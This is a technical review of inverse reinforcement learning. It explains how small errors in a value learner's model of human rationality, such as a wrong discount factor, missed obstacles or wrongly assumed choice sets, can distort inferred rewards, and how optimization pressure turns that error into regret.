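# Optimization pressure and small errors in a value learner's model of human rationality

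## Inferring values from imperfect behaviour

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people want, mostly from what they do, and then act accordingly. Its best-studied technical form is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. AI safety researchers became interested in IRL because nobody knows how to write down human values, while records of human behaviour are plentiful.

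People make mistakes. They put things off, forget passwords and misjudge odds. A learner that assumed every action was intended would infer that someone who missed a train wanted to miss it. So a value learner needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values produce their behaviour, including their errors. Every human model in use is a simplification. A slightly wrong model may do little harm, or it may lead to disaster when a powerful system searches hard for whatever scores best under the inferred values.

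An error in the human model can cause harm by distorting the reward that the learner infers, which some system then optimizes. Inference and optimization need separate analysis. Even if the inferred reward is proven to be close to the true one, heavy optimization may still turn the remaining error into harm, and a proof that optimizing a nearly correct reward is safe applies only if the inference produced such a reward.

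### One choice, forwards and backwards

A 2017 blog post by the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans gives the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works on it, which is tedious, or relaxes. If she works, she finishes the paper and later gets its value to her, minus a tiny penalty for lateness. If she misses the deadline, she gets nothing.

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, such as −1 for the day of writing, 0 for a day off, and 2 for the finished paper. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "work with probability 0.1 on each of the first eight days and 0.9 on the last". An observer can estimate Alice's policy from her behaviour but cannot see her reward function.

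Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by the discount factor, gamma. Suppose the benefit of the paper reaches Alice five days after she writes it. If her gamma is 0.9, the paper is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, on the day she has to decide. That is more than the tedium of 1, so she writes. If her gamma is 0.8, the paper is worth only about 0.66, so she relaxes.

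Real people don't follow such calculations exactly, so most work in IRL adds noise. The standard assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, β. On Alice's last day, ignoring discounting, working nets her 2 − 1 = 1 and relaxing nets 0, so she works with probability e^β / (e^β + 1). This probability is 0.5 when β is 0, 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.95 when β is 3. On this assumption people still make mistakes, but the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is.

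IRL runs the calculation backwards, inferring values from choices, so its conclusions depend on the human model. Suppose Alice declines to write when the benefit is again five days off. An observer who assumes a gamma of 0.9 must infer that the paper is worth less than 1.69 to her, while one who assumes 0.8 infers only that it is worth less than 3.05. If the true value is 2, the first observer has drawn a false conclusion about what Alice wants, even though the data are accurate. Economists have studied the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the probabilities of a person's choices reveal only the differences between the values of their options. Without further restrictions, more than one combination of discount factor, reward and beliefs can fit those differences.

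### Why behaviour alone does not settle it

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change how policies rank. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number to every situation, adds the (discounted) number to the reward on entering a situation and subtracts the number on leaving. Over a whole course of action, these changes cancel except for a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem: if the environment and discount factor are known and the noisy-rational (Boltzmann) model is correct, an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, when the Boltzmann model is correct, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order,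 at least in the environment under study.

Inferring a person's values becomes difficult when the observer doesn't know how the person errs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, so the person's behaviour is p(R). To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. Further observation would therefore add nothing, and the only remaining task is to split the policy into p and R.

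A person's behaviour alone does not uniquely determine their reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless of the reward it receives, so the two together fit the behaviour perfectly. Suppose Alice relaxes for eight days and writes on the ninth. She may be fully rational, with a reward function that gives 1 for exactly what she does each day and 0 for anything else. She may be fully anti-rational, with the negative of that reward function, and always choose what she likes least. Or she may have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. The anti-rational explanation generalises to every case. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two negations cancel.

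Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly portraits, and most of the paper goes to showing why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it (Kolmogorov complexity, the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of). Any program that outputs a fitting pair becomes a program that outputs the policy when one short instruction is added ("apply the planner to the reward"), so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The silly pairs take only a few more instructions than the policy, which can be wrapped in a planner that ignores its input or in a reward function that gives 1 for compliance. Their complexity is therefore within a small constant of the minimum. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original, so a preference for short programs hardly distinguishes them.

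How small "a small constant" is depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could rig a language in which the true pair is the shortest string. They restrict the result to languages that can express a handful of basic operations briefly, which seems fair. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't make Occam's razor work either. They also conjecture that the pair a thoughtful human would endorse is more complex than the silly ones, but their support for this is weaker and informal. They argue that the sensible pair has to include details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway a shopper's bids for chocolate as against wine, and that different cultures, and even the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a mistake. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible pair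 were the simplest, its exact opposite would be almost as simple.

An appendix to the paper illustrates the reversal with a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out that her opponent probably holds worse cards, or she may be in love with him, want him to win big, and take his confident manner as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in that hand, and the call is consistent with both. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining how she reached the decision, as well as the decision itself, could distinguish the two explanations. That requires first knowing what the variables in her head stand for. In practice, an observer would watch her play other hands, but would interpret them using many existing assumptions about people.

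Asking people to judge outputs also helps less than one might hope. Many current systems learn from people's choices of the better of two outputs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater's choice as a mixture of the quality of the options, the attention the rater pays, and a default leaning when attention lapses. For any candidate reward and any assumed levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed comparisons exactly. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or using a bigger reward model does not reduce this ambiguity.

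### From ambiguity to misspecification

In practice, researchers get an answer from IRL by fixing the human model in advance. For example, assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational with a certain gamma rules out the planners behind the reversed and music-box explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that they define what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their theorem makes the problem hopeless, because people regularly judge each other's motives and often agree. People must therefore share such assumptions, and a learner might need only a few of them.

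With this fix, the learner has one answer (up to the harmless ambiguities), but that answer may be wrong. In Skalse and Abate's notation, g is the way the person's true reward R* produces behaviour, and f is the human model. The learner observes g(R*) and infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) matches that behaviour. If f and g differ, the human model is misspecified, and R_h can be wrong even though it fits the data perfectly. They think it will never be realistic to remove misspecification completely. A wrong reward may be tolerable to someone who only wants to copy an expert driver, since any reward that yields good driving will do, but not to someone who wants to know what the person values, because the reward is the answer they are looking for.

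In a 2015 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an "easy goal inference problem". Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He thought even this easy version was wide open. If the aim of inverse reinforcement learning is to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the human is always better, and a perfect one gives perfect mimicry. But a system meant to do better than the human has to keep some parts of human behaviour and discard others as error, and a model's predictive accuracy doesn't show which parts are which. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He allowed that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted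 that they would extend to designing a city or running a company.

Steinhardt and Evans, who credit Christiano with many similar points, moved from the ideal case to the practical one, where data are limited and the human model is wrong in some ordinary way. The learner may be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that turns out to have closed, a learner that assumes full knowledge infers that they like walking. The learner may also be wrong about what the person can do, or about plans that run longer than the period of observation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, describes the same mechanism more generally: when a model leaves out something that shaped the choice, the learned reward can absorb it, so that beliefs and constraints look like tastes.

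Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference on Alice's nine days with two models of her behaviour. One treated her as optimal apart from random noise. The other allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives the present so much extra weight that starting tomorrow keeps looking better. After six days of relaxing, the noisy-optimal model assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. The model that allowed for procrastination never assigned this such a high probability. When Alice finished on the last possible day, the noisy-optimal estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had begun, and the model attributed her behaviour to a high level of noise. This is a single toy problem, and the gap between the models depends on the length of the deadline, but most IRL work uses the noisy-optimal model that failed here.

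They also describe a problem that more data would not solve. Bob smokes, and would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a huge range of hypothetical situations, but most people who know something about addiction would still reject it.

### Small errors, hard optimization, catastrophes

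"Small error" can refer to any of three quantities, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments about value learning. Model error is how far the predictions or parameters of the model of the human are from the truth, such as a gamma of 0.9 when the true value is 0.8. Reward error is how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, under a stated measure of distance. Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy the system chose instead of the best one available.

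Another example from Steinhardt and Evans shows how much model error, reward error and regret can differ. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly, so measured by its predictions the model error is 1 per cent. The reward error is enormous, because the model treats a sacrifice as a pleasure. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict slightly less well and so be rejected. One could object that in real life the way a person works on the task reveals the goal, so the true explanation should predict the finer details better. Steinhardt and Evans take this objection seriously but point out that, for years, language models that merely counted word sequences predicted better than models built on the tree structure of grammar, although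 linguists had good reason to believe in that structure. The regret depends on what the system can do. If a short-cut to the goal opens up, a system acting on the inferred reward would ignore it and keep the person at the boring task. If no short-cut ever opens, the same reward error might cause very little regret.

Once a system optimizes the inferred reward, that reward becomes a proxy for the true one, and Goodhart's law applies. *Against Proxy* states the economists' version of the law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. How hard the system optimizes then matters, and researchers measure this optimization pressure in several ways that don't always give the same result.

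One common measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence of the optimized policy from a starting policy. This is the average, over the optimized policy's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to make each choice than the starting policy was. If the starting policy picked some plan one time in a hundred and the optimized policy always picks it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. In best-of-n selection, a simpler procedure, the system draws n candidates from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The number n can itself serve as the measure, and it also gives a limit on the KL divergence, which is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for a hundred candidates. A third measure is how close the system comes to the highest attainable proxy reward, regardless of the starting policy. This can differ sharply from KL divergence, so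 the term "strong optimization" is unclear unless the measure is specified. A system that starts near the top can reach the optimum with hardly any KL divergence, while in a very large space of plans a divergence of 4 may leave the system far from the optimum.

Optimization can be catastrophic in a mild or a severe sense. In the mild sense, it leaves the person no better off than the starting policy would have. In the severe sense, it leaves them far worse off. Suppose the starting policy earns a true reward of 0 per day, the best possible policy earns 1 and the worst earns −1. A regret of 1 per day is then catastrophic in the mild sense, and a regret of 2 is the worst possible outcome.

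The distinction affects how to read the most alarming number in Armstrong and Mindermann. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that if the reward function could be anything at all, then for any policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. In the example, half the maximum is 1, the same amount the starting policy already loses. The theorem covers every policy, including leaving everything as it was, so it shows that any course of action is risky when nothing is known about how people err. Whether optimizing a *slightly* wrong reward is worse than doing nothing is a separate question that needs separate evidence.

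### Whether there is a true reward to miss

Calling a learner's inference wrong assumes that there is a right answer. If behaviour fits endlessly many pairs of values and biases, a sceptic may say, then perhaps there is no fact about which pair is right, and "reward error" is undefined. Christiano suspected that a mature cognitive science might find the question not well defined. Charlie Steiner's essay *Goodhart* goes further, arguing that even exact knowledge of a person's brain may leave room for several acceptable accounts of what the person wants, with no hidden true one for a learner to be uncertain about. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a philosophical version of the sceptic's case, drawing on David Hume and Isaiah Berlin. Records of choices are facts, and facts alone don't entail what ought to happen. If liberty, mercy and justice have no common scale, as Berlin held,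 then no single reward function can represent them all, so assuming that one exists is already a moral commitment. The paper relies heavily on Berlin's position, which is influential but disputed.

The formal results on misspecification assume that a person's values take the form of a reward function. Skalse and Abate posit a true reward function R* that generates the person's behaviour, and measure everything against it. Simulated experiments make the same assumption, because the experimenter writes down the reward function before the simulated person acts. The findings about how much loss a given mistake in the human model causes are therefore conditional on this assumption.

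That is a real limit, but it helps the sceptic less than it might seem. If several reward functions are acceptable interpretations of Alice's values, one can still compute a policy's regret under each, and a policy that does terribly under all of them is a failure whichever one is used. Alice may have no exact rate of exchange between free afternoons and finished papers, but a system that let her deadline pass because it had inferred that she didn't care would still be wrong about her. Where the acceptable interpretations conflict, regret has no single value, and the theorems don't apply as they stand.

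## How a wrong assumption about a bias distorts the inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from how often a person takes each option in each situation, for example waiting for a delayed reward on 62 occasions out of 100. The human model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability of those choices under any candidate reward function. The learner then looks for the reward function with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian learner keeps all the candidates and weights each by its prior probability times its likelihood.

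A value learner's assumptions about human bias are part of its likelihood function, and the learner usually holds them fixed while it fits the reward function. Since only the reward function can change, fitting it to the observed behavior distorts it to compensate, as far as possible, for any error in the assumed bias.

### A small slip in the discount factor

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 30 now and a reward of 100 ten steps later. She discounts at 0.90 per step, so the later reward is worth 100 × 0.90¹⁰, or about 34.9, when she chooses. If her choices are Boltzmann-noisy with a β of 0.1, she waits with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × 4.9)), or about 0.62.

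In the data, she waits 62 per cent of the time. Suppose the learner has the correct β and immediate reward, so that its only error is the discount factor. Odds of 62 to 38 imply that waiting is worth 4.9 more to her than taking the 30, so the later reward must be worth 34.9 to her at the moment of choice. This present value is correct. To recover the reward itself, the learner has to undo the discounting, and it assumes a factor of 0.95. It divides 34.9 by 0.95¹⁰ and infers that the reward is worth 58.2 to her, when the true figure is 100.

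For a reward R delayed by k steps, the learner infers the value R̂ that satisfies R̂ × 0.95^k = R × 0.90^k, so R̂ = R × (0.90/0.95)^k.

| Delay in steps (k) | Inferred reward as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 76.3% |
| 10 | 58.2% |
| 20 | 33.9% |
| 50 | 6.7% |

The same error in the discount factor distorts distant rewards more than near ones, because the delay is the exponent. If the learner assumes a factor of 0.95 for someone whose true factor is 0.80, it underestimates a reward one step away by only 16 per cent. If the true factor is 0.94, an error of only 0.01, it underestimates a reward fifty steps away by 41 per cent. If the learner errs in the other direction, assuming 0.90 when the true factor is 0.95, it overestimates a reward fifty steps away almost fifteenfold.

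Uneven shrinkage also changes the order of a person's values. If one thing worth 10 to her always arrives after one step and another worth 100 always arrives after fifty, the learner values them at about 9.5 and 6.7, so it ranks the less valuable one higher. This is only one example, but Skalse and Abate conclude from a general analysis that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

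The learner can't detect its error from these data, because the false value of 58.2 still predicts every choice frequency exactly if the observer changes the immediate reward from 30 to 20 or 50. More observations don't help either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a milder case, in which the person's behaviour fits some reward close to the true one, and even then no number of demonstrations removes the remaining bias.

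Offering the person the *same* reward at several delays would expose the wrong discount factor, because the learner would have to value that reward at 94.7 after one step and 6.7 after fifty. This is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, since the things that arrive late in life, such as a pension or good health in old age, are mostly different from those that arrive soon. Leaving the discount factor open makes the reward harder to identify. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study several experts who share a reward function but discount at different, unknown rates, and note that not knowing the rates enlarges the set of rewards that fit. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) instead takes the reward as given and infers how a person discounts from the moments when they switch from one action to another,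 since the two actions must be equally attractive at those moments.

### False beliefs and unnoticed obstacles

People also act on false beliefs about what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) simulated a user on a seven-by-seven grid who wants to reach a target but has the four direction buttons mixed up. She presses "left", expecting to go left, but goes down. A learner that assumes she knows the controls can explain this only by inferring that she values the squares below.

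Reddy and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by having a system optimize it and measuring how much true reward the system earned. A standard IRL method did poorly on this test, but it recovered accurate rewards when given an estimate of what the user believed about the buttons. The score combines the error in the inferred reward with the consequences of acting on it, so it doesn't show how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones.

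That estimate required outside information. The researchers watched the user on tasks whose rewards they already knew, and attributed any behaviour the rewards didn't explain to her beliefs. They needed tasks with different targets, because with only one target the learner could explain any button press by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight to it. A rival method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than the method that began from known tasks. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors.

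Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and their key presses fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. The researchers used this to build an assistant that replaced each key press with the action whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players crashed significantly less often with the assistant, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistant also slowed the craft by 30 per cent on average, which may account for part of the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that real people make systematic errors about how a system responds. It doesn't measure any distortion of the inferred reward, since the researchers knew the goal of the game in advance.

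A person can also know how the world works but fail to notice part of it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver on a small grid who earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Patches of ice carry no penalty, but on each one the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. The simulated driver tends to plan without considering the ice, and so drives over it.

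An observer who assumes full attention might conclude that the simulated driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave a learner with this assumption the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, so it only had to fit an extra reward for driving on ice between the cones, the amount of noise and the discount factor. Even so, it couldn't reproduce the driver's behavior. The driver drove over two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting imitation used the first patch, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

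Unlike in the discounting example, the wrong human model here leaves a visible misfit. The search could not account for all of the driver's inattention through the reward and attributed some of it to noise. How much warning a learner gets therefore depends partly on how flexible its reward function is. A learner with a separate reward for every move on every square could have matched the driver's choice frequencies at each square, leaving no misfit in those frequencies to warn that the human model was wrong.

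### Options the person never had

A choice is evidence about a person's values only when compared with the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the learner is wrong about those alternatives. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper, fuller bag in dull packaging. The learner assumes she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

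The error affects the denominator of the Boltzmann fraction, which sums exp(β × reward) over every option the person could have chosen. If the shopper considered only the flashy bag, the numerator and denominator are equal and the probability is 1 whatever she values, so her purchase is no evidence of her taste in packaging. But if the learner also includes the dull bag in the denominator, the purchase is probable only if she preferred the flashy one. The learner thus treats every option it wrongly adds as one the person considered and rejected.

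Freedman and colleagues tested this on four 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person demonstrates a route from one corner towards a goal in the opposite corner, which is worth 2. Crossing lava and taking steps both reduce the total reward. The person picks the best route from her own set of options, and the learner interprets it using a different set. They drew 24 random pairs of sets for each type of mistake. They measured regret against a learner with the right set of options, rather than against the best possible policy, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

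| Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| All the real ones, plus false ones | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some of the real ones, plus false ones | Yes | −0.00 | 0.60 |
| All the real ones, plus false ones | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some of the real ones, plus false ones | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

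Here "the best route" means the best in either set, the person's or the learner's. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so the wrong set often made no difference to what the learner did. The mean regret in the bottom row, 2.06, is about nine times the next largest, and the worst single case had a regret of 24.7. That case makes up half of the row's total, so the mean is a rough figure, but the large regrets are real and have a clear cause.

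The inference is worst when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the learner assumes she chose from. Suppose she can choose between only two routes, both long and both through a lot of lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set omits the route she rejected and includes several shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't have taken. Her route is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that she wants to spend as much time as possible in lava. It has updated towards the opposite of the true reward, even though her choice was sensible.

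If the learner's assumed set of options includes everything the person could really do, this complete reversal can't happen so long as she had at least two options of different value. The set then contains the route she rejected, which is worse than the one she took, and this partly constrains the inference. In the corresponding example from the paper, the learner still inferred that she disliked lava, though it wrongly concluded that she liked long journeys. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed set. This is sensible advice, but including an option the person never considered can also mislead the learner, as it does with the peanut buyer. In a further experiment, a simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the learner thought that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. That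 one extra route produced a regret of 0.67.

They also prove that some mistakes produce zero expected regret. This happens when the person would make the same choice from either set and the learner is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Every case in which the mistake hurts is then offset by one in which it helps by the same amount, which explains the matching figures of 0.04 and −0.04. Real oversights are unlikely to be this symmetric. Shoppers overlook dull packaging far more often than flashy packaging, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing sets at random isn't a realistic model of how people overlook things.

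### Biased behaviour can be more informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found, contrary to their expectations, that a perfectly rational person is not the ideal person to learn from. Suppose a person chooses between an option worth θ, a positive whole number, and an option worth nothing. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes the first, so her behaviour is the same whether θ is 1 or 100. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she sometimes takes the second, but less often the larger θ is. With enough observations, a learner that knows β can infer θ from how often she makes this mistake.

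Chan and colleagues tested how far this extends by simulating people with eight biases. These were Boltzmann noise, an illusion of control over chance events, optimism or pessimism, a distorted sense of gains and losses, attention only to the most intense moment of an experience, and three kinds of short-sightedness (a low discount factor, a fixed number of planning steps, and hyperbolic discounting). They used simulation partly because nobody can independently observe a real person's reward function. Inferring it from behaviour requires a model of the human, and any error in that model would carry over into the test.

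The main experiment used twenty randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the person's bias exactly, watched for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and calculated the probability of each candidate. With 30 steps, seven of the eight biases led to better inference than perfect rationality did, at least at their most favourable strength. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses. Many settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. Results were similar on a slippery five-by-five grid with holes and two rewards. There, a far-sighted person always headed for the larger reward, so the learner couldn't tell whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A person who planned five steps ahead went for the smaller reward whenever it was worth something, so the learner could tell.

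The clearest numbers come from a driving simulator, in which a driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, behind or ahead of two slower cars, while keeping up her speed. The learner has to infer which of four weights she puts on speed. When she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner can infer almost nothing about it. Its average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true weight) is 1.383, compared with 1.386 for a uniform guess. When she plans only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed makes her swing off the road to overtake. The log loss falls to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent on the true weight instead of 25.

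Good driving is weak evidence of accurate inference, as the results of a second inference method show. This method estimates one best reward function instead of weighing up candidates. For the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the inferred reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true one (1 would mean identical proportions between the weights). In this particular merge, a car optimizing that reward still earned 86 per cent of the available return, on a scale where driving straight on at constant speed scores zero. Chan and colleagues started the method's search from the true weights, an advantage that no real learner would have.

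All of these benefits depend on the learner having the correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inference became much worse in both the random environments and the driving simulator. Using the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the person had. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess, because observing the behaviour made it assign less probability to the true reward than before.

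On the slippery grid, a person who plans no more than four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for her to consider. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, since a Boltzmann-rational person would not go there otherwise. But she would behave the same way even if the top reward were worth far more to her.

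Chan and colleagues also found that approximate models can be good enough. In many cases, a learner that modelled the right type of bias but got its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that attributed a low discount factor to someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse. This seems to conflict with the discounting example, where the learner had the right type of bias and still lost 93 per cent of a distant reward. The results probably differ because Chan and colleagues used small environments with few candidate rewards. With only four possible values for each reward, a learner can be somewhat off and still pick the right one, and rewards in a ten-situation environment are seldom fifty steps away. The finding supports modelling the right kind of bias, but it gives little assurance that an approximate model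 is good enough over long horizons.

### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

Every human model so far gives a person one bias of one strength, which may not be true of real people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies on one shared reward function. Each policy added up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for the pedestrians) and used a learned estimate for later rewards. A separate component then estimated how much weight each depth of planning should get in each situation.

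On episodes held back from training, the standard method's top prediction matched the participant's action 54.9 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 62.9 per cent on the highway. Letting foresight vary raised these figures to 64.7 and 71.8 per cent. Because a more flexible model has an advantage, a better comparison is with a version that had the same set of policies and number of parameters but kept the mixture of depths fixed within each episode. That version reached 61.7 and 67.5 per cent, so the remaining three to four percentage points come from letting foresight change from moment to moment.

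Near a vehicle, the model's weights also shifted in opposite directions, toward shallow planning in the crossing task and toward deep planning on the highway. If that is right, no single planning depth would suit both tasks, and a learner that fitted one to pedestrians would make systematic errors about drivers. However, the size of each person's shift on the highway reproduced poorly between training runs, so this evidence is weaker than the prediction scores.

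Kim and colleagues give a short proof that adjusting the discount factor can't substitute for modeling a planning horizon. A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives every future step some positive weight, whereas a person who looks five steps ahead gives the sixth step none, so a learner using any such factor will count some reward that the person ignored. If the person's horizon also changes with the traffic, a learner that assumes a fixed horizon will mistake her short-sighted moments for indifference to what lies ahead and her far-sighted ones for unusual concern about it. Correcting for the average person, or even for her own average, would leave both errors in place.

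Better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred reward is closer to the truth. A method that copied behaviour without inferring any reward predicted actions better still, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The reward functions inferred with and without variable foresight were also fairly alike, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues decline to treat the learned reward as the participants' true one. They found that a single fixed horizon describes people less well than a changing one, but they can't measure how much the fixed horizon distorts the inferred values, because nobody knows the participants' true reward functions.

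## Conditions under which reward error stays proportional to model error

No human model is perfect, so anyone building a value learner needs to know how much a more accurate model improves the inferred reward. The results so far are mixed. Chan and colleagues' simulated learners often did well with roughly the right bias, but assuming a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.90 shrank a distant reward by 93 per cent. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a human model with arbitrarily small error can still lead to a badly wrong reward. They also give a condition under which this cannot happen.

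### Measuring the two errors

In this set-up, a list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function. For a driver, θ might hold the weights she puts on speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The learner picks the θ with the highest likelihood.

Model error is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the human model predicts for someone with her values. If she waits for a delayed reward 62 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.70) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.30), or about 0.015. Hong and colleagues use both a worst-case error, which is the largest divergence in any situation, and an averaged error, which weights each situation by how often the person is in it. A model that is wrong about drivers only on ice has a large worst-case error, but its averaged error is small if the roads rarely freeze.

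Reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ. If the true weights are 1 and 0 and the learner infers 0.8 and 0.1, the reward error is 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.05. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward is identifiable, so that a learner with the right human model would find it. Skalse and Abate object that rewards that are close by this measure can rank policies in opposite orders, and that in most real cases no single reward fits the data best.

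### An accurate model and a badly wrong reward

The instability theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. However small the allowed model error, even by the stricter worst-case measure, there is a person whose behaviour stays within that limit but whose inferred reward is wrong by a squared distance of more than half the maximum possible.

The proof starts from the actions the learner has seen and the θ it inferred from them. It then takes a true θ far from the inferred one and supposes that people with those values are unusually likely to take exactly the observed actions, but otherwise behave as the human model predicts. Because a single point on a continuous scale carries almost no probability, this exception hardly changes their overall behaviour, but it completely changes what the observed actions reveal about their values.

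Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit, a problem with only one situation and no later consequences, in which the learner sees one action. As a made-up example of such a case, suppose a person picks a point on a line, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the point she likes best. The human model predicts that her choices scatter around θ in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. She picks 0.2, so the learner infers that θ is 0.2.

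In fact her θ is 1. The model is right about people with any other θ, but people whose θ is 1 choose from a strip 0.001 wide around 0.2 far more often than it predicts. Their probability density there is 2, and the model predicts about 0.01. No other value of θ gives the observed choice a density above 1.6, so a learner whose model included the strip would correctly infer a θ of 1. The learner whose model omits it has a squared error of 0.64, out of a possible 1. Yet the strip holds only 0.2 per cent of her choices, and the KL divergence is about 0.009. Making the strip a thousand times narrower cuts the divergence to about 0.000009 and leaves the reward error at 0.64.

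The worst-case squared error exceeds the theorem's figure of one half of the maximum only when the inferred θ lies within about 29 per cent of the range from either end, as 0.2 does. If the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, the farthest true value is half the range away, and the squared error is a quarter of the maximum. That is still a large error, so the conclusion is the same.

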